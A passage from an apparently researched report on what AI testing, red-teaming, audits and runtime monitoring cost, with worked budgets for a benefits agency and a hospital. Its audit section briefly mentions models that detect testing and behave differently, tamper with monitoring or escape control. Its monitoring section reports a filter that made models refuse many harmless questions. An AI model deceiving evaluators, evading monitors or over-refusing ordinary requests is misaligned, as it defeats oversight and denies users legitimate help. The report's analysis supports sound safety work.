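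Newer work reports larger savings than Hugging Face found in April 2026. In one example from *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), 60 of 296 coding tasks were enough to estimate an agent's success rate to within 0.8 percentage points. This cut the cost from $114 to $20, a factor of 5.7. The same paper also selected tasks to expose failures, using a fifth of the tasks on another coding benchmark. Of the tasks a language model picked as difficult, 91.7% revealed a failure, compared with 64.5% of tasks picked at random. Finding failures is closer to what a deployer wants from a quick check after a change. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* ranks models in nearly the same order with 17% of the runs.

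It is still unclear how much careful selection of test tasks improves on random sampling. Ndzomga found that random subsets gave unreliable rankings, because an unlucky draw could be very poor. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which simple random sampling performed well, particularly for new systems. OpenHands, a widely used coding agent, has a testing tool that can limit a run to a fixed random sample during development. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) rejected one selection method because choosing the tasks would have cost more than running all of them.

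Most of these methods also use results from many different models. A deployer has successive versions of one system, and *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) is unusual in studying that situation. It compares reusing past results, keeping a fixed subset of questions, and choosing each question based on the answers so far. Until there is more evidence of this kind, the agency could run a small set after minor changes and the full set before major releases.

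### Falling prices and rising bills

Waiting may not make testing cheaper for a deployer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) combined benchmark results with token prices from April 2024 to November 2025. For models that offered the best value, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best models were larger and wrote much longer chains of reasoning. Across all the models in the data, the cost of running a benchmark stayed level or rose.

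The best result can become more expensive even as the price of computing falls. In an example from the paper, the price falls tenfold, but a small gain in accuracy requires 100 times as much computing, so the best result costs ten times as much as before.

The evidence is thinnest for agents. Gundlach and colleagues have plenty of data on science questions and competition mathematics, but only 21 data points for SWE-bench Verified, the only agent benchmark of the three. They estimate that costs there fall by a factor of 4.7 a year, but the margin of error is wide enough to include no fall at all. Costs can fall sharply in individual cases. Princeton University reports that the leaderboard's general-purpose agent answered 28.5% of GAIA questions for $2,828 with OpenAI's o3 model from April 2025, before any savings from reusing stored text. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, released five months later,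 the same agent reached 74.5% for $178.

Whether a deployer's costs fall or rise depends on which models it chooses. If the company in the earlier example moved to a cheaper model of equal ability every year, and prices fell fivefold, its bill of $76,800 would drop to about $15,000. If it always used the best model and costs tripled, the bill would be about $230,000. Keeping the same model usually saves nothing, because vendors rarely change a model's price after release. Gundlach and colleagues found only one such change among the proprietary models in their data, although Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of o3 fell by 80%. A deployer therefore normally has to switch models to benefit from falling prices, and each switch requires a full retest.

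### The labour of writing and renewing tests

Digital Applied claims that successful teams spend 60–80% of development time on evaluation. This figure probably comes from Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on testing AI products. In hamel.dev's *How much of my development budget should I allocate to evals?* (2025), they report only that they spent 60–80% of development time on "error analysis and evaluation" in the projects they had worked on. They don't give the number of projects or a record of hours, and they don't say whether other successful teams do the same.

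The estimate also covers more than testing. Husain and Shankar expect most of the effort to go into error analysis, which means reading a system's outputs, noting what went wrong and grouping the faults. They compare evaluation to debugging, which is part of development and has no separate budget line. A company that used this estimate to add 60–80% to its development budget would therefore count some hours twice.

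Their longer guide, hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, is more useful for a budget because it gives quantities. It recommends starting with about 100 varied records of the system at work and having a subject expert annotate at least 30 of them without help from a model. An automated judge needs 100–200 expert-labelled examples for each type of failure it looks for. The set of cases for repeated testing often grows to 100 or more. Teams typically review at least 100 fresh records every two to four weeks, because products and users change and old test cases become outdated. These numbers are advice based on experience rather than on a study.

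Public benchmarks spare their users most of this work because the tasks and answers are already written. A benchmark can help the agency choose which model to try first, and the agency can often read published results for free instead of paying for its own run. The agency still has to write the tests of its own disability rules.

Here is what the claims assistant's tests might cost in their first year. The numbers of labelled and reviewed examples follow the guide. The number of test cases, the prices and the times are illustrative assumptions, including staff time at $60 an hour.

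| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running the tests | 200 cases × 8 repeats × 12 releases × $0.10 | $1,920 |
| Grading | 19,200 drafts × 5 automated judges × $0.01 | $960 |
| Writing the cases | 200 cases × 30 minutes | $6,000 |
| Labelling examples for the judges | 5 judges × 150 examples × 10 minutes | $7,500 |
| Reviewing recent claims to renew the tests | 100 a month × 10 minutes | $12,000 |
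| Total | | $28,380 |

Labour makes up 90% of this total. A run of 200 cases costs $20, compared with $790 for the seven benchmarks, because the assistant reads a file and writes one draft instead of working through dozens of steps. In the second year, with the cases written and the judges ready, the total would fall to about $14,900, of which labour would still be 81%.

Which savings are worth pursuing depends on where the money goes. For a company that runs agent benchmarks, doubling the number of repeats doubles the main expense. The agency could double its repeats for another $2,880, so it has little reason to shrink its test set. It has much more reason to limit the number of automated judges, since each takes about 25 hours of an expert's time to prepare. hamel.dev advises building judges only for faults that persist after the obvious fixes, and running expensive tests less often once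 the system always passes them. It makes an exception for tests of serious harms, such as checking that a legal assistant keeps information confidential, which it says should run before every release even if the assistant has never failed them.

The review of recent claims is the largest cost and the least certain. It would fall from $12,000 a year to $1,560 if it took 30 minutes a week, the time that Lenny's Newsletter, introducing an interview with Husain and Shankar, says is needed after the initial setup. With 100 records to review every four weeks, that allows 72 seconds per record, which is enough to judge a short customer-service chat but not to check a disability claim and its medical records. The agency should therefore time its examiners on a few dozen real claims before it settles on a figure.

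## What do red-teaming and independent audits cost?

Most of the cost of red-teaming and independent audits is labour, as with the claims agency's own tests, but this labour is scarcer and more expensive. Prices are also harder to find than for benchmarks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) notes that AI developers usually share non-public information with outsiders under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

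### What a red-team exercise pays for

The hours that experts spend trying to make a system fail are only part of the cost. Before they start, the owner has to give them accounts, documents and usually a copy of the system that they can test without doing damage. Each attempt uses computing, which costs the same as in any other test. Someone has to keep the results secure, because a list of unrepaired faults would help an attacker. The experts then write a report, and after engineers repair the faults, the experts test the system again, since a repair can fail or cause a new fault.

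METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, reports that in 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks red-teaming some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. At an assumed $200 an hour for a specialist, three weeks (about 120 hours) would cost $24,000, excluding the time Anthropic's staff spent preparing access and fixing the vulnerabilities.

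An organisation can use its own staff, hire contractors, automate the work or run a bug bounty, which pays members of the public for each valid fault they report. The table shows what each option might cost the claims agency. All the quantities are illustrative assumptions, including the hourly rates of $60 for agency staff, as before, and $200 for contractors.

| Approach | What makes the cost rise | Calculation | Cost |
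|---|---|---|---|
| Own staff | Hours taken from other work | 180 hours, including retests | $10,800 |
| Contractors | Hours at a higher rate | 180 hours, plus 40 hours of agency time to prepare | $38,400 |
| Bug bounty | Valid faults to reward, and all reports to read | 10 rewards of $1,000; 150 reports × 1 hour; 100 hours for a safe copy and retests | $25,000 |
| Automated | Attempts, and suspicious results to read | 5,000 attempts × $0.10; 250 results × 10 minutes; 80 hours of set-up | $7,800 |

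These approaches find different faults, so the agency can't choose on price alone. Its own staff know the disability rules but may miss the same faults as the designers, whereas contractors have seen other systems fail. In a bug bounty, the agency pays rewards only for valid reports, but it can't control how many reports it receives. Reading 1,000 of them would cost $60,000, even if none was valid. The agency also couldn't give participants access to real medical records, so it would need a copy of the system filled with invented claimants.

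Automated red-teaming costs much more to set up than to repeat. Another run of the same size would cost $3,000, so the agency could afford one after every important update. It could therefore hire contractors before the first release and turn the faults they find into automated tests.

### Four levels of assurance

An auditor also checks what an organisation claims about its safety work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for companies that develop the most capable models, known as frontier models. At higher levels, the auditor has to rely less on the company's word.

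| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | What the audit can miss | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; a few key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of training and test logs; records of computing use; past incidents; staff from several departments | Problems in whatever was not sampled; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
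| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; any system, process or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

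An AAL-1 auditor might report finding no sign, in three weeks of tests, that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could also rerun some of the company's tests, compare its records with what staff said in interviews, and conclude that the company had followed its own rules for releasing the model. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

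The paper attaches "very high uncertainty" to its prices and doesn't divide them into staff, computing and other costs. The single price range for the top two levels is especially doubtful, because AAL-4 needs teams and hardware that AAL-3 does not. Several of the paper's many contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out such assessments. They know the work well, but their organisations stand to gain if demand for it grows.

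The lowest estimate is at least plausible. At $200 an hour, $300,000 would pay for 1,500 hours of work, or six people for just over six weeks.

An audit's conclusions also go out of date, sometimes within days or weeks, as the company changes its models and the software around them. A developer that bought an AAL-1 audit for each of four major releases in a year would pay $1.2 million to $2.4 million, which is in the price range of an AAL-2 engagement.

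### Why access and time raise the price

A quick test of a finished model is cheap because the evaluator needs little more than a way to query it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests miss important risks. A model may do harm while the company uses it internally, long before release. The danger may also depend on whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model, which testing the model alone can't show. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

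Investigating these risks takes months of reading logs, tracing decisions and interviewing staff. The auditor needs specialists who can interpret each kind of evidence, and the company's engineers must spend time answering questions.

Deeper access also makes a leak more damaging. In *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026), METR describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Such rules make it harder to move staff between projects when one team is overloaded. Evaluators also have to defend their own systems. METR (2026) investigated two security incidents that year with the help of consultants. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

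Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors use monitored devices or work at the company's offices. They also want a test environment where the company can't observe or influence the tests, so that it can't prepare for them. Automation and reusable infrastructure could make all this cheaper, but auditors may spend the savings on more computing as the risks grow.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

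In September 2026, Anthropic promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. It announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace.

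Donations to METR from foundations, pooled funds and individuals cover most of the remaining cost and allow it to work without a fee. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses significant quantities of free tokens from them and does not put a dollar value on those tokens. An evaluator with less support might have to charge a fee.

Anthropic also has some control over what the public learns from this spending. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose where the redactions mattered. It had fewer rights in an earlier and much smaller review of one section of an Anthropic risk report. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings"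 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review altogether, although it asked for no redactions.

Anthropic pays its other main embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, directly. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. These sums are planned investments in building capacity, not the price of an audit. Spread evenly, they would total at least $400 million a year, enough for 80 audits at $5 million each.

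OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If they work full time, that is about 4,000 hours, or $800,000 at the assumed rate of $200 an hour. This figure excludes the cost of computing, security and management, but is not far below the $1 million estimate for AAL-2.

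In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research lab Transluce says its staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers computing, devices, infrastructure and workspace. Transluce doesn't state what these are worth or how many of its staff will take part, so the pilot's cost can't be worked out.

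OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access that Transluce requests, and Transluce will report the refusals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but considers Altman's promise unmet.

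Neither the Transluce pilot nor the Accenture partnership meets AAL-3. That level requires the auditor to have the authority to examine anything in the company, which Transluce lacks, and to be paid by someone other than the company, which Accenture is not.

### Who should pay the auditor?

An auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to avoid a harsh verdict. Anthropic accepts this and says that evaluators should be paid from a pooled fund or by government, but that it is paying Accenture itself because neither source exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture is also tied to Anthropic as the largest user of its coding tool, Claude Code.

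Auditors funded by donations don't have to charge the developers they audit, but the donations can create other ties to those companies. In its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Transluce discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. If Transluce had applied the same rule in 2025, it would have had to replace more than a third of its revenue.

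*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many evaluators share funders and former staff with the AI industry. It examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that publishes an independence standard called AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects that the standard does not cover evaluators' recent industry jobs or pending job offers, and that it lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

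He also points out that a company can use future access as leverage over an evaluator, even one who charges nothing, because the evaluator's work depends on the company inviting them back. A pooled fund would not solve this problem unless it also took the choice of evaluator away from the company.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic and too small to act as a check on it. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. He argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors, and adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

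METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest, and it regards independent funding as a way to keep its research accurate. Apollo Research considers the right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. Such disclosures help readers decide how much to trust a finding, but they don't address Gyges's point about authority. That would require a law or binding contract giving the evaluator rights that the company can't withdraw.

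Stricter independence rules would also make audits cost more. Brundage and colleagues call for cooling-off periods when people move between AI companies and auditors, which would shrink an already small pool of experts and probably raise their pay.

Even a fully independent auditor may not be able to give buyers the certainty they want. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. If she is right, a $5 million audit would give the auditor far more evidence than a $500,000 one, but the verdict might not be much more reliable.

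### What an ordinary deployer would pay

Few of these prices apply to the claims agency. It trains no frontier model and has no secret model files to protect, so it lacks most of what a frontier auditor examines. Even the cheapest AAL-1 audit would cost more than ten times the agency's first-year testing bill of $28,380, and it wouldn't cover the disability rules. The agency can instead read the published results of its vendor's audits. It may pay a little towards those audits through the price of the model. A $1 million audit spread over 10,000 business customers would come to $100 each.

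For its own assistant, the agency could commission a smaller review like the one Kim and colleagues designed. The reviewers first establish who is responsible for each stage of the system's life. They interview the people involved, including managers, developers, users and people the system affects, and examine the data and test results. They then score the system against a list of good practices and write a report with recommendations.

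Such a review might take 140 hours of an outside expert's time: 40 for ten interviews, including preparation and notes, 60 for documents and test results, and 40 for scoring and writing. At $200 an hour, that comes to $28,000. Another 60 hours of agency time would bring the total to $31,600, about a tenth of the lowest AAL-1 estimate. These hours are assumptions, and they would rise if the agency had kept poor records and the expert had to reconstruct past decisions from interviews.

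Kim and colleagues tried their method on a large company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They used it to identify problems specific to each system, and six practitioners gave their views on the method. This evidence is early because the researchers ran both trials themselves and did not test whether following their advice improves results.

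Kim and colleagues note that problems are usually cheaper to fix when found early. If a review before release showed that nobody was responsible for reopening wrongly refused claims, the agency could assign the job in an afternoon. After a failure, it would have to find staff for the work while claimants waited for their money.

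## What does monitoring add to the cost of running a system?

The claims agency pays for tests and audits a few times a year, but its monitors check every claim, so their cost grows with the number of claims. Researchers have measured fairly well how much computing monitors need. People usually cost more than the computing, as in Goujon's modelled budget, where human roles made up 60% of the running cost.

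### What a monitor computes

The cheapest monitors are fixed rules, which catch only the problems somebody anticipated. For example, software can search each draft for another claimant's identity number, or check that every medical record mentioned in the draft exists. An ordinary processor can apply simple text rules in under a millisecond, so the main expense is the staff time to write and update them.

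A small classifier is a program trained on labelled examples to sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless. The simplest count words and short sequences of letters, and run on ordinary processors. Others are small neural networks that usually need a graphics processor (GPU), a more expensive chip that also runs language models.

A probe works on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. In its simplest form, the probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, and a high total suggests a problem. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds little computation. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) describes probes built from only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, and reports that this kind of detection adds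 about 4 milliseconds to a request.

A second language model can also act as a judge, checking whether each exchange breaks a written policy. The agency could change that policy by editing a sentence, whereas a classifier would need new examples and retraining. However, the judge has to process the whole text again.

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) gives approximate formulas for the computing each monitor adds. In these formulas, H is the number of activations the probe reads per token, L is the number of tokens in the exchange, and P is the number of parameters (learned numbers) in the monitoring model. The monitored model had 32 billion parameters, and the exchanges averaged about 440 tokens.

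| Monitor | Arithmetic operations per exchange | Result in their test |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 2H | 10,200 |
| Probe on the average of all tokens | LH + 2H | 2.27 million |
| Rolling probe (highest-scoring stretch of 16 tokens) | 2LH + 2L | 4.53 million |
| Probe that learns which tokens matter | 4LH + 5L | 9.05 million |
| Language model, 4 billion parameters | 2PL | 3.42 trillion |
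| Language model, 7 billion parameters | 2PL | 6.99 trillion |

A language model with P parameters performs 2PL operations to process L tokens, because each token requires one multiplication and one addition per parameter. By this formula, the monitored model performs about 28 trillion operations per exchange. The smaller monitoring model adds about 12% to that, and the rolling probe adds less than a millionth. Neither monitoring model in this test wrote out a verdict. A monitoring model that explains its reasoning needs more computing because it also has to generate text.

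The rolling probe detected 91% of harmful responses as the model was writing them and raised false alarms on 1.7% of safe ones. The smaller monitoring model detected 95%, with false alarms on 5.8%.

A probe adds little computation only if its operator can read the activations of the model that wrote the answer. Guan and colleagues also tested the probes on answers from smaller models, and had to feed those answers through the 32-billion-parameter model to obtain activations. That extra pass takes about 28 trillion operations, roughly eight times as many as the smaller monitoring model needs. The rolling probe also became less accurate, detecting 77% of harmful responses from one model and 59% from another. The claims agency cannot read its model's activations because it rents the model and receives only text. Unless the vendor offers a probe, the agency should use a classifier or a judge.

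### Overheads measured in the laboratory

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, timed each safeguard around LLaMA-2-13B, an older open model, on one Nvidia A100 GPU with inputs of 2,048 tokens:

| Component | Time | Share of the model's own time |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 310 ms | – |
| Perplexity filter, which flags statistically unusual text | 42 ms | 13.5% |
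| Content moderation | 28 ms | 9.0% |
| Computing quality measures | 15 ms | 4.8% |
| Logging and storage | 3 ms | 1.0% |
| Checking permission for tool use | 0.08 ms | 0.03% |
| All safeguards | 88 ms | 28.4% |

These percentages describe extra waiting time. The effect on cost is smaller. With all the filters and measures switched on, the same machine handled 11.7 requests a second instead of 14.1, so each request used about a fifth more machine time. The overhead also fell with longer inputs, to about 12% of the model's own time at 8,192 tokens, because the model's processing time grows faster than the filters'. An estimate from short chats could therefore overstate the relative cost of monitoring long claim files.

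Some safeguards cost far more to run. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 of them. The most expensive, SmoothLLM, runs several rounds of processing for each request, which increased response time and energy use by more than 400% on Llama-3.1-8B.

In the same study, a perplexity check added very little to the cost, but it made the six models refuse 43–45% of ordinary, harmless questions, compared with less than 3% without it. An owner who compared only computing costs would choose a monitor that made the service almost unusable.

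### Passing only some traffic to a costlier monitor

Most requests are harmless, so an owner can run a cheap monitor on all of them and a costlier one only on doubtful cases. The average cost per request is then:

c = c₁ + e × c₂

With two monitors in sequence, the average monitoring cost per request is c₁ + e·c₂, where c₁ is the cost of running the first monitor on a request, c₂ is the cost of running the second, and e is the share of requests that the first passes to the second. If the second monitor costs 20% as much per request as the main model but runs on only 5% of requests, it adds 1% to the computing bill.

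*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea within a single probe. The probe starts with the simple weighted sum and stops if the result is clear. Otherwise, it adds terms that capture interactions between activations, rechecking after each addition. It performed about as well as the full calculation while using, on average, only slightly more parameters than the simplest probe.

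In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built a three-stage monitor and tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. The stages are rules, a small classifier on an ordinary processor, and a compact neural network on a GPU. At Amazon's cloud prices of 15 December 2025, checking a million requests cost $2.77 with the small classifier, $6.80 with the compact neural network and $13.54 with a larger GPU model.

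The paper reports a saving of up to five times, which is close to the cost ratio between the small classifier and the larger GPU model. Its worked example for the staged system shows a smaller saving. When 20.3% of requests went on to the compact GPU model, the paper gives an average cost of $3.58 per million, compared with $6.80 for the compact model alone, a factor of 1.9. This overstates the saving because the calculation includes only the cost of the stage that decided each request. Requests that reach the GPU have already passed through the classifier, so the average cost should be $2.77 + 0.203 × $6.80 = $4.15, a factor of 1.6.

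The prices also assume that the owner pays for a machine only while it is working. A million requests keep the compact GPU model busy for less than seven hours. Renting the GPU all month so that it is always ready would cost about $734. If the system gets little traffic, idle time can cost far more than the monitoring.

The saving came with lower accuracy. On kinds of attack that were missing from its training data, the small classifier confidently passed 72% as harmless, so the GPU model never saw them. When the GPU model checked every request, it caught 97.5% of the same set of attacks. Even on familiar attacks, the three-stage system scored 0.91 on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, while the classifier alone scored 0.97, because the rules at the front settled some cases wrongly. An owner should therefore also send the GPU model a random sample of the requests judged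 harmless, to find out which attacks are being missed.

### What developers report from production

Anthropic has published overheads for two generations of a safeguard against jailbreaks. The early version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations. *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the current version adds about 1% to computing.

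Most of the difference comes from staging. A probe now screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's researchers tested this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, without letting it affect the answers. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05% of requests. The paper also gives the new system's overhead as 3.5% of the previous safeguard's overhead. If the previous safeguard added 23.7%, the new one adds about 0.8%, which fits the rounded figure of 1%.

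OpenAI spends a larger share. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing in some recent launches, or as much as 19% on top of the computing used for other purposes. OpenAI's reasoning model checks content against a detailed policy, and it checks images and video repeatedly while the system generates them. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers first choose what the reasoning model should review. The two companies' figures cover different safeguards and products, so they don't show which company monitors more efficiently.

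A deployer can now rent a similar judge cheaply. OpenRouter's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, an undated price listing for a model released in October 2025, lists prices of $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens. If the judge read 2,000 tokens and wrote 200 for each request, a million requests would cost $210. The claims agency's files are longer, but if the judge read 20,000 tokens and wrote 200 for each claim, judging all 100,000 claims would cost about $156 a year.

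OpenAI warns in its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* that the judge can be slow and needs a lot of computing, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. If an expert on $50 an hour took one minute to label each of 10,000 examples, the labels would cost about $8,300. Replacing the judge, at $210 per million requests, with the classifier, at $2.77, would recover that cost after about 40 million requests. At a million requests a month, that would take more than three years, so the case for training a classifier has to rest on accuracy or speed.

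### The people who read the alarms

The computing bill is often small beside the cost of having people check what a monitor flags. That cost depends on five things besides the number of requests:

Cost = N × [p × d + (1 − p) × f] × t × w

N is the number of requests, p is the share that are bad, d is the share of bad requests that the monitor detects, and f is the share of good requests that it flags. Each review takes t hours, and reviewers earn w per hour.

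Suppose a service handles 1 million requests a month and 0.1% of them are bad. A monitor that detects 90% of the 1,000 bad requests flags 900 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 good requests, that adds 9,990, leaving 10,890 for people to review. At three minutes each and $50 an hour, the review takes 544.5 hours and costs $27,225, nearly three times the $10,000 it costs to run the model at one cent a request.

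The quality of the monitor changes the result dramatically:

| False alarms | Bad requests detected | Reviews a month | Cost of review | Cost per bad request found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 10,890 | $27,225 | $30 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 1,899 | $4,748 | $5 |
| 1% | 30% | 10,290 | $25,725 | $86 |
| 3.9% | 90% | 39,861 | $99,653 | $111 |

Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% saves about $22,500 a month. The owner could spend up to two cents more per request on a better monitor and still save money. A judge would cost much less. At the earlier prices, it could re-examine all 10,890 flagged cases for about $2. If it dismissed nine-tenths of the false alarms and kept every real problem, the review bill would fall to about $4,750. In practice, a judge would also dismiss some real problems, so the owner would have to test it on labelled cases first.

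A buyer can't judge a monitor by its review cost alone. Llorente-Saguer compared safety classifiers at a false-alarm rate of 1%. ShieldGemma, with 9 billion parameters, detected only 30% of harmful prompts, while Llama Guard 3 detected 93% and WildGuard more than 99%. The review bill would be nearly the same for all of them, because false alarms make up most of it. The prompts were short and in English, so the ranking could change on other traffic.

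The last row of the table comes from a problem with tuning a probe's threshold. Guan and colleagues set the threshold to give 1% false alarms on a small calibration set, but the rate on new data was 3.9%. The calibration set contained only 51 safe responses, too few to measure a rate of 1%. The new data also consisted of responses to attempted jailbreaks, so ordinary traffic might cause fewer false alarms. If the same increase happened in use, an owner who had hired reviewers for a 1% rate would need almost four times as many. Testing the threshold on a few thousand ordinary requests before launch costs much less than discovering the problem afterwards.

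False alarms matter less when problems are common. Suppose 5% of the agency's 100,000 drafts a year contain a serious error, and its monitor has the same 90% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate. The monitor would flag 4,500 bad drafts and 950 good ones. Reviewing each flagged draft for 15 minutes at the agency's $60 an hour would cost $81,750 a year, but more than four in five reviews would find a serious error. The agency could reduce this bill more by improving the assistant than by improving the monitor.

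An owner can avoid human review by blocking every flagged request automatically, as the developers' safeguards do, but false alarms then block users' legitimate requests. At the refusal rates Anthropic measured, a million requests would lead to about 3,800 extra refusals with the early safeguard and 500 refusals with the current one. A refused chat message is a nuisance, but a benefits agency can't refuse a claim just because its monitor flagged it, so it has to pay for reviewers.

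### Problems the monitor misses

In the example of 1 million requests, the monitor misses 100 bad ones, or about one in 9,900 of the 989,110 requests it didn't flag. To find ten of them by random sampling, reviewers would have to read about 99,000 unflagged requests, at a cost of nearly $250,000. A sample of 1,000 costs only $2,500 but will probably contain none. If so, the owner could conclude only that fewer than about 0.3% of unflagged requests are bad, which would allow for almost 3,000 a month.

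Random sampling works much better for common errors than for rare ones. If 5% of drafts are wrong, a sample of 400 gives an estimate within about two percentage points, 19 times out of 20. For rare but serious problems, the owner should concentrate on requests that scored just below the alarm threshold, cases users complained about, and types of request where an error would do the most harm. A small random sample is still useful for finding problems nobody expected.

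Monitoring depends on good records. To investigate an error, the agency needs the claim, the draft, the examiner's changes, the monitor's score, and the versions of the model, prompt and reference documents. Storing these records costs little. If each of 1 million monthly requests produced 20 kilobytes of text and the owner kept it for two years, the archive would level off at 480 gigabytes and cost about $14 a month, assuming a price of $0.03 per gigabyte a month. The staff time needed to control access to the records, remove personal details and delete old files would soon cost more than the storage.

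The hardest thing to monitor is accuracy when the right answer arrives late. A claimant may take months to appeal, and the appeal may take months more. If outcomes arrive after six months, the agency will have decided about 50,000 more claims before it learns whether its first decisions were right. Appeals also miss most wrongly approved claims, because claimants rarely appeal decisions in their favor.

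The agency can get an earlier answer from the 2% of claims that a supervisor re-examines, if it picks them at random. At $60 an hour, re-examining them costs $30,000 a year. If the true error rate is 5%, an estimate from one month's sample of about 167 claims could easily be off by three percentage points, so the agency might not notice a rise to 8% for some time. Six months of samples reduce the margin to about 1.4 points, but by then many claimants will have received wrong decisions, and correcting those is a separate expense. To detect a rise sooner, the agency would need a larger sample. Re-examining 1,000 claims every month would cost $180,000 a year.

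### The monitoring bill in a hospital

Outcomes in health care are also late and uncertain, and the potential for harm is greater. A hospital might use a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If a nurse responds to a warning and the patient stays well, the hospital can't easily tell whether the treatment worked or the alarm was false. Clinicians have to read the patient's record and decide which is more likely.

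A hospital also needs to test the model on its own patients, who may be older or sicker than those in the developer's data, and whose records may be organised differently. The costs below are a modelled example. It assumes that clinicians and data analysts cost $100 an hour and that reading one patient's record takes ten minutes.

| Task | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | 300 records × 10 minutes, plus 50 hours of analysis | $10,000 |
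| Accuracy checks in the first year | 4 × (150 records × 10 minutes, plus 15 hours of analysis) | $16,000 |
| First-year total for one model | | $26,000 |

Ten such models would cost $260,000 in the first year. This is about 0.01% of income for a large hospital that takes in $2 billion, and nearly 0.9% for a small one that takes in $30 million. If the small hospital had a surplus of 1%, or $300,000, checking ten models would use up most of it.

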